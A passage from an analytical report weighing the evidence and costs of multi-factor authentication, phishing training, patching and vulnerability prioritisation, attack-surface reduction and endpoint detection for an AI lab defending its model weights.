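Device-based challenges overall stopped 94% of phishing-based attacks and 76% of targeted ones, according to the underlying paper as quoted in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*. Security questions, such as the user's last login location, stopped as little as 10% of phishing. Nobody who used only security keys fell for targeted phishing during the investigation, but Thomas and Moscicki don't say how many such users there were, and people who choose keys are probably more careful than average.

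The "targeted" attackers were criminals who charged about $750 to break into one account and sometimes kept sending messages for over a month. That price is within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation, so even an amateur can hire someone who gets past a quarter of text-message challenges. The study has no comparable data on OC4.

### Why MFA looks weak at the level of the firm

Of the eleven controls Marsh McLennan tested in 2023, MFA had the weakest association with fewer claims. The ratio was 1.25 for MFA on remote logins, a little below the 1.44 for broad use. Marsh McLennan takes this as evidence that MFA helps only when firms apply it broadly.

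Incomplete coverage is a large part of the explanation. At the Microsoft rates, the 7.6% chance that a firm with 1,000 protected accounts loses at least one rises to 16% if ten accounts lack MFA, and to 44% if fifty do, again assuming that compromises are independent. A firm with 95% coverage could still truthfully tell its insurer that it uses MFA. According to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, the gaps are mostly in service accounts, which software uses with nobody present to touch a key. Old login protocols that accept a password alone are another gap, and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) advises firms to remove them when they enforce phishing-resistant MFA. In late 2023, Russian state hackers guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that lacked MFA.

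MFA also protects only logins. Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that attackers got in through software exploits in 32% of the intrusions with a known entry point that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. To use an invented figure, if a third of a firm's incidents began with a stolen or guessed password, even perfect MFA would prevent only that third, and the ratio would be 1.5 (1 / (1 − 1/3)). A ratio of 1.44 could therefore describe a control that stops almost all the attacks it is meant to stop.

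Woods and Seymour suggest in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* that the attackers may also differ. Marsh McLennan works with large organisations, which may face criminals with the resources to take over a phone number, whereas most attacks on a random Microsoft account are low-effort guesses.

The statistics are weak too, because Marsh McLennan tested each control alone. Woods and Seymour cite an industry study in which 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. A login check doesn't restore encrypted files, so the firms with MFA were probably better prepared in other ways. That preparation should make MFA look better in the claims data, so it can't explain the low ratio. Differences in firm size could.

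Incomplete coverage and other routes of entry probably explain most of the discrepancy. They would also explain why phishing-resistant MFA was associated with only a 9% lower breach likelihood than other MFA in Marsh McLennan's 2025 data. A firm should expect a reduction of about that size if one breach in eleven starts with phishing that gets past a weaker second factor.

Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) recommends phishing-resistant MFA on the grounds that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. That figure seems to count attempts, more than 97% of which are attacks on passwords. Most of these are guesses that a text-message code would also stop, so the figure is almost no help in estimating how much protection a hardware key adds over a text-message code.

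### What keys cost a lab of 2,000 people

The hardware is cheap. Yubico's *YubiKey 5 NFC*, a 2026 product page for a widely used key, lists a price of $58, with 6% off orders of 200 or more. Yubico also sells simpler, FIDO-only keys from $29. Each employee needs two keys, so that losing one doesn't lock them out. Support has no list price, so the hours, wages and loss rate in this estimate are assumptions.

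| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keys | 4,000 at $54.52, replaced every four years | $55,000 |
| Lost keys | 5% a year | $11,000 |
| Enrolment | 30 minutes per person every four years, at $200 an hour | $50,000 |
| Help desk | 1,000 hours at $60 | $60,000 |
| Staff locked out of their accounts | 500 hours at $200 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | **about $275,000** |

That is $138 per person, less than a quarter of it for hardware. Choosing the $29 keys would save only about $30,000. A full-time engineer to convert older systems that don't support FIDO could double the total. The cost of lockouts is the most uncertain item. In a Google experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when the site asked for it. A spare key on the employee's keyring or in a desk drawer should reduce that problem, but nobody seems to have published a figure for lockouts at AI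 labs.

A lab that uses app codes already pays for a help desk and lockouts, so upgrading to security keys adds about $115,000 a year. Ordinary crime alone doesn't justify that expense. With a 9.6% yearly incident rate and a $4 million average loss, a 9% reduction in incidents avoids about $35,000 of expected loss a year, or $0.30 per dollar spent. The case for keys therefore depends on preventing theft of model weights. If a theft would cost $100 million and keys also made it 9% less likely, the upgrade would pay for itself once the annual risk of theft exceeded about 1.3%. The 9% figure comes from ordinary breaches and may be too high or too low for weight theft, but a frontier developer could hardly be confident that its risk is below that threshold.

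### Phishing training is a poor substitute

Training tries to reduce the number of people who fall for a fake login page, whereas a FIDO key makes the login fail even if they do. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, from a set of ten. Employees who clicked on the link saw one of four kinds of training page, depending on their group, or only an error page if they were in the control group.

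Training reduced the click rate by 1.7 percentage points on average, a relative reduction of 9.5%. The choice of email mattered far more. A fake password notice fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a message about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. There was no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked.

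The effect is small partly because few people read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later, which may be because the exercise taught them something or because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because finishing a static page had no such benefit.

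If an attacker emails all 2,000 employees of a lab and fools 10% of them, 200 will click. Training would prevent about 34 of those clicks, and the attacker may need only one. If the annual course takes an hour, it costs the lab $400,000 in staff time at the same $200 an hour, which is more than the keys and all their support cost.

The trial also helps calibrate the insurance data. In 2023, firms that ran phishing tests had a ratio of 1.76, which corresponds to 43% fewer incidents and is better than MFA's ratio. Tests may have benefits the trial didn't measure, such as teaching staff to report suspicious emails, but it is very hard to see how the trial's 9.5% reduction in clicks could lead to 43% fewer incidents. Most of the difference in incidents probably reflects how well the firms are run.

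### Where the return ends

When phishing for codes stops working, one way attackers can get around the login is to deceive the help desk. The caller pretends to be an employee who has lost a phone or key and asks for a reset. If the help desk agrees, the employee's real key no longer protects the account. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a shift from email to voice deception, with groups targeting IT help desks to bypass MFA. Voice phishing, which includes these calls, started 11% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, while email phishing fell from 14% to 6% in a year. SecurityWeek reported that voice phishing was the most common way into cloud systems, at 23%.

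These calls take more time and skill than sending emails, as a Mandiant executive told CyberScoop. MFA therefore still makes the attacker's job harder, but an OC3 group has the time and skill to make the calls, and so do many OC2 attackers. The shift away from email isn't universal. *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026), from Cisco Talos' incident-response team, reports that phishing was again the most common way in, accounting for over a third of the cases where the team could determine how attackers got in.

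The remedies are mostly procedures. Genuine resets are rarer when employees have a spare key, so the help desk can insist on a video call or a visit in person. Firms also have to disable weak backup methods, because a $58 key adds little protection to an account that still accepts a text message instead. An advisory board of forensic firms and police, convened by NetDiligence, warned in early 2026 that attackers routinely get in through text messages, email codes and old login methods that firms leave active.

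Attackers can also bypass MFA by stealing a session token. After a login, the site gives the browser this token so that the employee doesn't have to log in again for every page. An attacker who copies it can use the account without a password or key. FIDO stops a fake page from obtaining a token, because the login never completes, but it can't stop malicious software on the laptop from copying one. Token theft, fake pages that relay logins, and two other advanced methods together made up less than 3% of identity attacks in Microsoft's early 2025 data, according to a blog post by the security vendor SOCRadar. Since MFA blocks most of the rest, these methods must account for a much larger share of successful attacks on firms that have it. Shorter sessions, and tokens that work only on one device, limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token.

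Neither measure helps much if the attacker controls the laptop itself. The attacker can wait until the employee touches the key and then act through the employee's session, from the right device and address. This is well within reach of OC4, which RAND's experts gave a better than 80% chance of finding and using a zero-day against an average company. At that point, spending more on keys adds no protection, and the money is better spent on securing the laptop and limiting what its user can reach.

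## Patching and removing exposed systems

MFA does not stop an attacker who bypasses the login by exploiting a software flaw. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making flaws a more common starting point than stolen credentials for the first time in the 19 years of its annual report.

A firm can install the vendor's fix sooner, or it can take the system off the internet so that outsiders can't reach the flaw. There is far more data on patching, but removal, unlike patching, also works against flaws that nobody has reported.

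### From discovery to the last machine

A typical flaw goes through four stages:

1. Someone finds it, often years after a programmer introduced it.
2. A well-meaning finder reports it privately to the vendor. By the convention that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the vendor finishes one sooner.
3. The vendor releases a patch, and the flaw gets an identifier in CVE, a public catalogue. Attackers can now compare the old and new code to work out what the flaw was.
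4. Each firm tests the patch and installs it on one machine after another.

A firm is exposed from the day an attacker has a working exploit until the firm has patched the last machine the attacker can reach. Before the patch comes out, the flaw is a zero-day, and the firm can do little except disconnect the system. After that, how long the firm stays exposed is mostly up to the firm.

In 2025, at least two groups exploited SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, before the patches came out in late July, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Patching on the first day would have protected a firm only from the three later groups.

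Administrators often delay patches on purpose. The minutes of a briefing for American insurance regulators, NAIC's *Cybersecurity (H) Working Group Virtual Meeting* (2024), mention a flaw that attackers were exploiting a week after its patch came out. Daniel Woods, one of the presenters, explained that many firms hadn't installed it yet because a patch can break the VPN, the software remote staff use to reach the company network, and those staff may then lose a day's work. For a lab with 2,000 remote staff at $200 an hour, a lost day would cost $3.2 million. If one patch in a hundred failed that badly, each untested patch would cost $32,000 on average. Trying the patch on a few machines for some hours first would avoid much of that cost without leaving the flaw open for weeks.

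### Attackers move faster than firms

Google reports that the average time from patch to first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. The average can be negative even if attackers don't exploit most flaws before they are patched, because it covers only flaws that are exploited at all, and a single zero-day used for a year before its patch offsets 52 flaws first exploited a week after theirs.

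Measures that are less sensitive to extreme cases also show attackers moving quickly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). The median time for a flaw to enter it fell from 8.5 days to 5, according to the security vendor Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) followed about 40,000 flaws published between March and December 2025. Roughly 130 entered the catalogue within seven months of publication, 70 of them within the first week. Attackers had started even earlier, because CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it.

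Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days in Verizon's latest data, while the share of KEV flaws that firms had fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes records that the security vendor Qualys contributed to the report. These records count each flaw on each machine as a separate instance. Firms closed the median instance nine days after detecting it, but 35% were still open four weeks after the flaw entered the KEV catalogue, and 9% had no prospect of closing soon. The 43-day figure seems to be so much longer because it measures the time until a firm has patched its last machine. It is the more relevant figure because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

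Abbasi notes that the number of instances grew 7.7-fold in four years and concludes that only automated patching, not extra staff, can close the gap. This conclusion serves a security vendor's interests, and some of the growth may reflect a longer catalogue and more customers. But firms do seem to be falling behind even though they work as fast as before.

Delaying updates also increases the risk from stronger attackers. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) estimates how firms with different update habits would have fared between 2008 and 2020 against advanced persistent threats (skilled, often state-backed groups that choose their targets). Installing every update immediately gave the lowest risk. In months when an attack and an update both happened, the odds of compromise were about five times as high if the attack came first. The paper suggests that firms that can't keep up should consider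 updating only in response to reported flaws. Because these estimates rely on detected attacks, they may understate how often the best attackers get in despite updates.

### What insurers found

Coalition, an American cyber insurer, reported in 2023 that customers with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim. Customers running software that its vendor no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely, the highest ratio for any factor Coalition tested, according to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*. One reason for the difference may be that a firm can patch an ordinary flaw, whereas unsupported software gets no more patches, so every new flaw in it stays open. Firms that run such software probably neglect other security work too, so replacing it is unlikely to cut their risk by the full 73% that the ratio implies.

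The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that patching speed was the best technical predictor of claims. Marsh McLennan ranked it second in two studies with companies that scan networks from outside. In the first study, the only better predictor was the scanning company's overall security score, which includes patching speed.

In Gallagher Re's study, revenue and industry predicted claims better than any technical measure, just as size mattered more among the web hosts. A big firm attracts more attackers and has more machines to patch.

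Woods and Seymour represented Coalition at the regulators' briefing, and their review cites Coalition's figures. Coalition also warns its customers about flaws as part of its service, so it has an interest in showing that patching works. Gallagher Re and Marsh McLennan reached similar conclusions from other data, which makes the general finding more credible than the exact ratios.

### Patching the likely few

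*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that the median company fixes only 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. But attackers ignore most flaws. The paper found signs of exploitation for 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%, over six and a half years, and earlier work put the share at about 5%. Using a stricter definition, Rapid7 confirmed exploitation of 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, which it puts at 0.8% of disclosures.

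The traditional way to choose which flaws to patch first is by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10. It measures how much damage a flaw could do and how easy it is to exploit, but not how likely anyone is to exploit it. The KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates each day the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It is a machine-learning model trained on attacks recorded by sensors around the world. Version 3 used 1,477 variables for each flaw, including its age and vendor. The most informative kind of evidence was whether exploit code was public.

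Suppose a firm has 10,000 open flaws that resemble the published ones. The table applies shares from *Introducing EPSS v4* by Empirical Security, the company that maintains EPSS. The KEV row uses older results from Jacobs and colleagues, for December 2022.

| What the firm patches | Fixes needed | Fixes that address a flaw attackers use within 30 days | Share of exploited flaws covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
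| Everything | 10,000 | about 4% | 100% |
| CVSS score of 7 or higher | 5,070 | about 6% | 75% |
| Highest EPSS scores | 600 | 47% | about 75% |
| Flaws in the KEV catalogue | 50 | 53% | 6% |

These shares imply that attackers somewhere will exploit about 375 of the 10,000 flaws in the next month. If each fix costs $200 (an invented figure), fixing the 600 flaws most likely to be exploited would cost $120,000 and cover about 280 of the 375, or **about $430 per exploited flaw**. Fixing the other 9,400 would cost $1.88 million and cover about 95 more, **at about $20,000 each**. A median firm could fix the 600 within a month, since it can fix about 1,550 flaws in that time.

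KEV covers little because CISA lists far fewer flaws than the sensors detect. It is still a good place to start, because attacks on each listed flaw have been documented. According to The Record, CISA ordered federal agencies in June 2026 to combine the catalogue with three other criteria: exposure to the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must also check whether attackers have already broken in, according to CyberScoop. The check is necessary because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

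EPSS did worse in an independent test. Martinuz and Ceravolo took each flaw's EPSS and CVSS scores 30 days after publication, excluded flaws already in the KEV catalogue, and used each scoring method to pick 5% of the rest. They then counted how many of the flaws added to the catalogue over the next 180 days had been picked. Of the 40 added flaws that were published in 2025, EPSS had picked 16 and CVSS had picked 5. Of the 11 published in the first quarter of 2026, EPSS had picked 3 and CVSS had picked 4, which is too few to show which method is better. In both periods, more than half of the added flaws had been picked by neither method.

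Coverage probably fell from 75% to 40% largely because the prediction task was harder. The test left out flaws already in the catalogue, and continued use of a flaw that attackers have used for years is easy to predict. The test also counted catalogue entries instead of sensor detections. Severity scores had another problem. Flaws tied at 9.8 took 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the 2025 CVSS list, so the tie-breaking rule determined most of the list. Both periods predate the current version of EPSS, which is 23% better on its makers' own measure, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

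For an AI developer, the bigger weakness of EPSS is the narrow range of attacks it learns from. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors mostly watch the edge of networks and recognise only attacks for which someone has written a signature. A low score is therefore decent evidence that ordinary criminals will leave a flaw alone, but weak evidence about whether OC4 attackers will. A frontier lab should patch internet-facing systems and anything on the path to the weights regardless of their scores, and use EPSS to rank the rest.

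### AI models that find flaws

The number of known software flaws has started to grow much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to the model so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

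Fixing flaws went much more slowly than finding them. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws. Outside experts and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic notes that most of the 90-day period still lay ahead and that it had probably missed some patches. But serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

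Every fix also creates work for the firms that have to install it. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. If the firm in the worked example had five times as many open flaws and attackers used the same share of them, the 6% most likely to be exploited would number 3,000, almost twice what the firm could fix in a month. Nobody knows yet whether attackers will keep using the same share. It could fall if most of the new flaws are obscure, or rise if AI makes exploits easy to write.

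AI could help attackers find zero-days and more quickly turn published fixes into exploits. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) reports that CISA cited AI's help to attackers as a reason for its directive. Data through 2025 show little of this effect. Google attributes the vast majority of that year's successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures. Verizon's figures predate the newest models.

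The most likely change is at the bottom of RAND's scale, where few attackers could find and use a zero-day in 2024. If a model does most of the work of finding and using one, fast patching will protect less against amateurs than it used to.

AI developers can use the same tools in defence. Anthropic has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts. Business customers of its scanning product used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. A lab should be able to do the same for software it writes, but it still depends on the vendor to patch a commercial VPN.

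### Taking systems off the internet

Removal doesn't require anyone to know which flaws a system has. Suppose a lab has 20 internet-facing systems, each with an independent 2% yearly chance of a break-in through a zero-day and another 2% through a flaw with an available patch. These rates are invented. The table shows the chance of at least one break-in in a year.

| | Current patching | Instant patching |
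| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 exposed systems | 56% | 33% |
| 5 exposed systems | 18% | 10% |

Removing 15 of 20 exposed systems and patching the other five as slowly as before reduces risk more than patching all 20 perfectly. If the systems are equally risky, removal is better whenever the share of systems a firm can remove is larger than the share of its risk that comes from flaws with a patch. That share of risk shrinks as attackers strike earlier.

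Some systems are easy to remove. Shutting down a forgotten test server takes a few hours and may even save work overall, because nobody has to patch it again. Systems that staff or customers need are harder to remove. Woods advised the regulators that firms should take old software offline if they can neither patch nor replace it.

Insurance data suggest starting with remote desktop services and self-hosted email. Coalition found that firms whose remote desktop service was reachable from the internet were 2.5 times as likely to file a claim. The service gives someone outside the firm full control of a computer, so both technical support staff and ransomware gangs use it. The insurer At-Bay recorded email claims from 0.19% of firms that ran Microsoft's Exchange mail server, compared with 0.14% for Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for Google's. Cloud email is still reachable from the internet,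 but the provider patches the servers. These ratios, too, are upper estimates of what a change would achieve.

Companies often hide internal systems behind a VPN, so that only the VPN gateway faces the internet. This concentrates the risk in a device that attackers favor. The insurer Coalition found about three times the usual claims among firms with exposed Fortinet devices, and about five times among those with one exposed Cisco product. Google reports that espionage groups target VPNs and routers, which usually can't run EDR. One backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, far longer than the 90 days for which firms typically keep logs. A lab should therefore patch the gateway first and store the gateway's logs on another system for more than a year.

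A smaller attack surface helps against every tier that attacks over the internet, because even a state can't send an exploit directly to a server it can't reach. States with stocks of zero-days can still use them against the gateway or against employees' laptops, which have to open web pages and emails from outside.

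## Endpoint detection, application allowlisting and host hardening

A lab can make its employees' laptops harder to take over and easier to monitor, though it can't stop attackers from reaching them. Host hardening switches off features and privileges that an attacker could use, application allowlisting lets only approved programs run, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) flags behaviour that looks like an attack.

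### One document on one laptop

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, describe an attack that MITRE staged in 2022 to test EDR products. It imitates real criminal malware:

1. An employee opens a Word document from an email, and a macro (a small program inside the document) runs.
2. The macro downloads a malicious program and starts it.
3. The program connects to the attacker's server and changes the laptop's settings so that it will survive a restart.
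4. It downloads a second tool, which searches the employee's email for passwords.

Hardening and allowlisting can both stop this attack without identifying it as malicious. Hardening can stop it at step 1 if the firm has disabled macros in files from outside, because the document then opens and nothing else happens. Allowlisting can stop it at step 2, because the laptop won't run a downloaded program that isn't on the list.

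EDR does have to recognise the attack. Word seldom downloads and launches a program, so this behaviour is suspicious. In blocking mode, the EDR software stops the program. Otherwise it raises an alert and can send the data to a central server. *After the Breach* (2024) explains that analysts there merge related events and judge whether the alert is real. If it is, they can cut the laptop off from the network, ideally before the attacker uses the passwords. Of the 22 products in MITRE's test, 19 had blocked the attack by step 2, and two more blocked it later.

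### Coverage

Hardening at scale needs a central tool that applies the same settings to every machine and restores them when someone changes them. An attacker who takes over that tool controls every machine it manages. AAP's *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) reports that intruders at one company triggered simultaneous factory resets on more than 200,000 devices in 79 countries in 2026. They probably did this through a central management system, so a lab should protect its own about as carefully as its model weights.

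EDR needs a sensor on every machine, which fits Marsh McLennan's 2025 finding that breach likelihood fell 10% with each additional 25% of computers covered. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the same analysis found a further decrease among firms that used blocking mode, though those firms are probably more careful in other ways too.

The steady gain from each extra quarter of coverage probably applies more to criminals than to advanced groups. Suppose a lab has EDR on 1,900 of its 2,000 machines. A criminal who successfully phishes a random employee has a 5% chance of landing on a machine without EDR. After ten such successes, the chance of having landed on at least one is 40%. An advanced group that is already inside can search for one of the 100 machines without EDR and work from there. Against that group, going from 50% to 95% coverage may achieve little,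 and the last 5% may matter most. Even full coverage of laptops and servers leaves out most routers and VPN gateways.

### What the product tests found

*An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Karantzas and Patsakis, 2021) reports the most discouraging test results. More than half of its 112 attacks on products from most of the leading vendors succeeded, and most of the successful ones raised no alert.

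Some vendors improved their products during the study. Microsoft's first version missed one of the four attacks and failed to stop another. An updated version detected all four and blocked three. The researchers then changed their files but kept the same general techniques, and one attack again succeeded undetected. A good score against known attacks is therefore weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts to the product.

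The results of a recent commercial test look far better. AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) tested 12 products in 50 scenarios each. Every scenario had up to three phases: taking over a first machine, spreading to others, and stealing or damaging data. Every product stopped every attack at some point. In the first phase, the products blocked 74% to 100% of attacks, averaging 90.5%.

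The first phase is the closest match to the 2021 test, which mostly measured whether an attacker could get a malicious program running on one machine. Between the two tests, the share of attacks that got through fell from more than half to about a tenth. Products have probably improved, but the tests also differ. Karantzas and Patsakis chose the products themselves and designed their attacks to attract as little attention as possible. AV-Comparatives tests vendors that choose to take part, and lets those that fail stay anonymous, as two did. Stopping an attack in the last phase may also be too late. AV-Comparatives itself assigns such a stop 75% of the cost of a full breach.

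Results differ widely between kinds of attack, which averages don't show. The table shows how many products blocked each of several other attacks that MITRE staged in 2022.

| Attack | Products that blocked it |
| --- | --- |
| Login with a stolen password, then a malicious program | 21 of 22 |
| Changing settings to survive a restart | 16 of 22 |
| Two attacks that imitate a system administrator | 12 and 15 of 22 |
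| Attack on a Linux machine | 9 of 17 |

The low scores on attacks that imitate administrators are unsurprising, since real administrators do much the same things every day. Shen and colleagues point out that MITRE had taken these attacks out of a longer chain, so the products had less context than they would in a real intrusion. The Linux result is more worrying for AI developers, because the servers that train and run large models mostly use Linux. Five of the 22 vendors didn't support Linux. These results are four years old, though, and the products may have improved since.

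Vendors' own summaries of such tests deserve little trust. After MITRE's 2020 round, CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across 20 steps of an attack. Shen and colleagues note that those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of them and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm, so it raised alarms for only 64, or 37%. That isn't necessarily a bad result, because one early alarm can be enough to stop an intrusion. But when the software records a step without raising an alarm, the record helps defenders only if someone looks for it.

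Several vendors claimed 100% again after the 2025 round, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025). That round imitated one criminal group and one Chinese state-sponsored group. Only 11 vendors took part, down from 30 in 2022. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew because of the resources the tests demand, according to SC Media's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations results bared*. So buyers can no longer use MITRE's tests to compare most of the big products.

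AV-Comparatives' newer detection test may be more useful. It follows a 14-stage attack and counts immediate alerts separately from data that someone has to investigate, according to AAP's *Nine Enterprise Security Solutions Certified in AV-Comparatives 2026 EDR Detection Validation Test* (2026). It also checks how many needless alerts a product raises while administrators do harmless work.

### Someone has to read the alerts

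*SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating investigations, reports that hundreds of high-priority alerts a day remain even after software has filtered out duplicates and minor events. An analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate each one. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts a day would require 75 hours of analysts' work every day. A smaller lab may get fewer alerts, but it still needs someone to investigate them at night.

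Staffing one analyst position around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. An analyst who works 230 eight-hour days works 1,840 hours, so the position needs about five people. The costs in the table are for a lab with 2,000 machines that spends an assumed $150,000 a year on each analyst. The licence prices are AV-Comparatives' list prices for a five-year contract for 5,000 machines, so a smaller lab may pay more.

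| Item | Cost per year | Per machine per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EDR licences | $32,000–190,000 | $16–95 |
| One seat, staffed around the clock (5 analysts) | $750,000 | $375 |
| Enough analysts for 300 alerts a day (15) | $2.25 million | $1,125 |

Staff therefore cost at least four times as much as the most expensive licence. A product with many false alarms raises staff costs further. AV-Comparatives assumes that failing its accuracy check adds $1.76 million a year to a firm's costs, or about $350 per machine in its model firm of 5,000 computers. This is only a rough guide, because it is a 2015 survey estimate adjusted for inflation, but a product with a cheaper licence can easily cost more overall if it wastes analysts' time.

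Preventing ordinary crime doesn't save enough to justify the full cost of EDR and the analysts to monitor it. Compounding Marsh McLennan's figures gives a 34% reduction in the yearly chance of an incident with full EDR coverage. If that lowers the chance from 14.6% to 9.6%, and an incident costs $4 million, EDR avoids about $200,000 a year in expected losses, which roughly covers the most expensive licences. One staffed analyst seat brings the total cost to $940,000 a year, so better protection of the lab's weights has to be worth about $740,000 a year to make up the difference. If a theft would cost $100 million, EDR and the analysts would have to cut its annual probability by about 0.74 percentage points. A reduction of that size seems likely for a lab that criminals and industrial spies are actively targeting.

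Analysts also make mistakes. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate alerts, experienced analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. If three of the 300 daily alerts were real, analysts with that record would mistake 60 to 90 false alarms a day for real attacks and miss a real attack every two or three days.

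The AI agent in *SIR-Bench* recognised 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. It passed on about as many false alarms as people do and missed fewer attacks, but the comparison is loose because the human figures come from operational data rather than from the same cases. The agent can also work at night. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes a system that looks for parts of an attack that earlier alerts missed. Microsoft's experts reviewed 1,764 of its alerts and judged that 83.7% had uncovered a missing stage. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, but even a much lower figure would mean that the first alerts often show only part of an intrusion. AI could reduce the number of analysts a lab needs, though letting it close alerts about the weight servers unsupervised would be risky.

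Firms that can't staff a seat can buy managed detection and response, in which an outside team watches the alerts and acts on them. The team serves many customers, so it should cost each one less than five analysts would. For a lab with 2,000 machines, the service is cheaper than staffing a seat at any price below $375 per machine per year.

The strongest numbers in favour of managed monitoring come from a study that Sophos, a vendor of these services, commissioned in late 2024. Adam, in *ROI の定量化*, the Japanese version of Sophos's article about the study, reports on 282 insurance claims from 232 organisations:

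| Protection at the time of the attack | Median claim | Recovered fully within a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional endpoint protection | $3 million | 18% |
| EDR or similar tools, no managed service | $500,000 | 27% |
| Managed service | $75,000 | 47% |

All the organisations had already made a claim, so the study measures how much an attack cost and can't show whether monitoring made attacks less likely. The study adjusted for industry and size, but the groups were small, and firms with a managed service may notice and claim for minor incidents that others overlook. These problems are unlikely to explain all of a fortyfold difference in claim size, but Sophos profits from the result and the true effect is probably smaller.

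Its finding about working hours is easier to overrate. According to Adam, 91% of ransomware attacks start outside the period from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. The hours outside that period make up 70% of the week, so 70% of attacks would start then even if attackers chose times at random. Attackers do seem to prefer nights and weekends, but a team that works office hours would be absent for most attacks even without that preference.

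Marsh McLennan's evidence on round-the-clock monitoring is mixed. In 2025, it was among the features associated with better outcomes. In 2023, 88% of firms had at least basic monitoring, and 85% also had a more advanced package that included round-the-clock cover. The ratios for the two imply that the 3% with only basic monitoring had almost no incidents. Chance is a better explanation for this than harm from the advanced package, because the group would contain only 30 firms in a sample of 1,000.

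### A criminal and an advanced group on the same laptop

Suppose that a criminal with purchased tools and an advanced group (OC4) each attack a laptop that has all three controls.

| Control | Criminal with purchased tools | Advanced group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardening | The usual opening is gone, and another firm is easier | Uses a zero-day in a program that the firm has to allow |
| Allowlisting | The malware isn't on the list and doesn't start | Misuses trusted programs that are on the list |
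| EDR and an analyst | Familiar tools trigger an alert | Tests its tools on the same product in advance, disables the sensor, or moves to a device without one |

Intruders may be able to disable the sensor. Once Karantzas and Patsakis had administrator-level control of a machine, they blinded or shut down several products, in most cases without triggering an alert. None of these tests shows how often intruders do this in practice. A lab can make it harder by denying employees administrator rights on their own laptops, and it can treat a sensor that suddenly stops reporting as an alert.

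EDR still gives the defender some advantage over an advanced group, because a theft takes many steps and one noticed step can expose it. If each of ten steps has an independent 20% chance of leading an analyst to the intruder, the chance of getting through all ten unnoticed is 11% (0.8¹⁰). That figure depends heavily on the steps being independent. A group that disables the sensor at the second step is much less likely to be caught during the other eight, and a group that has practised against the same product may have cut the 20% to nearly zero.

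### Where an AI lab should use allowlists

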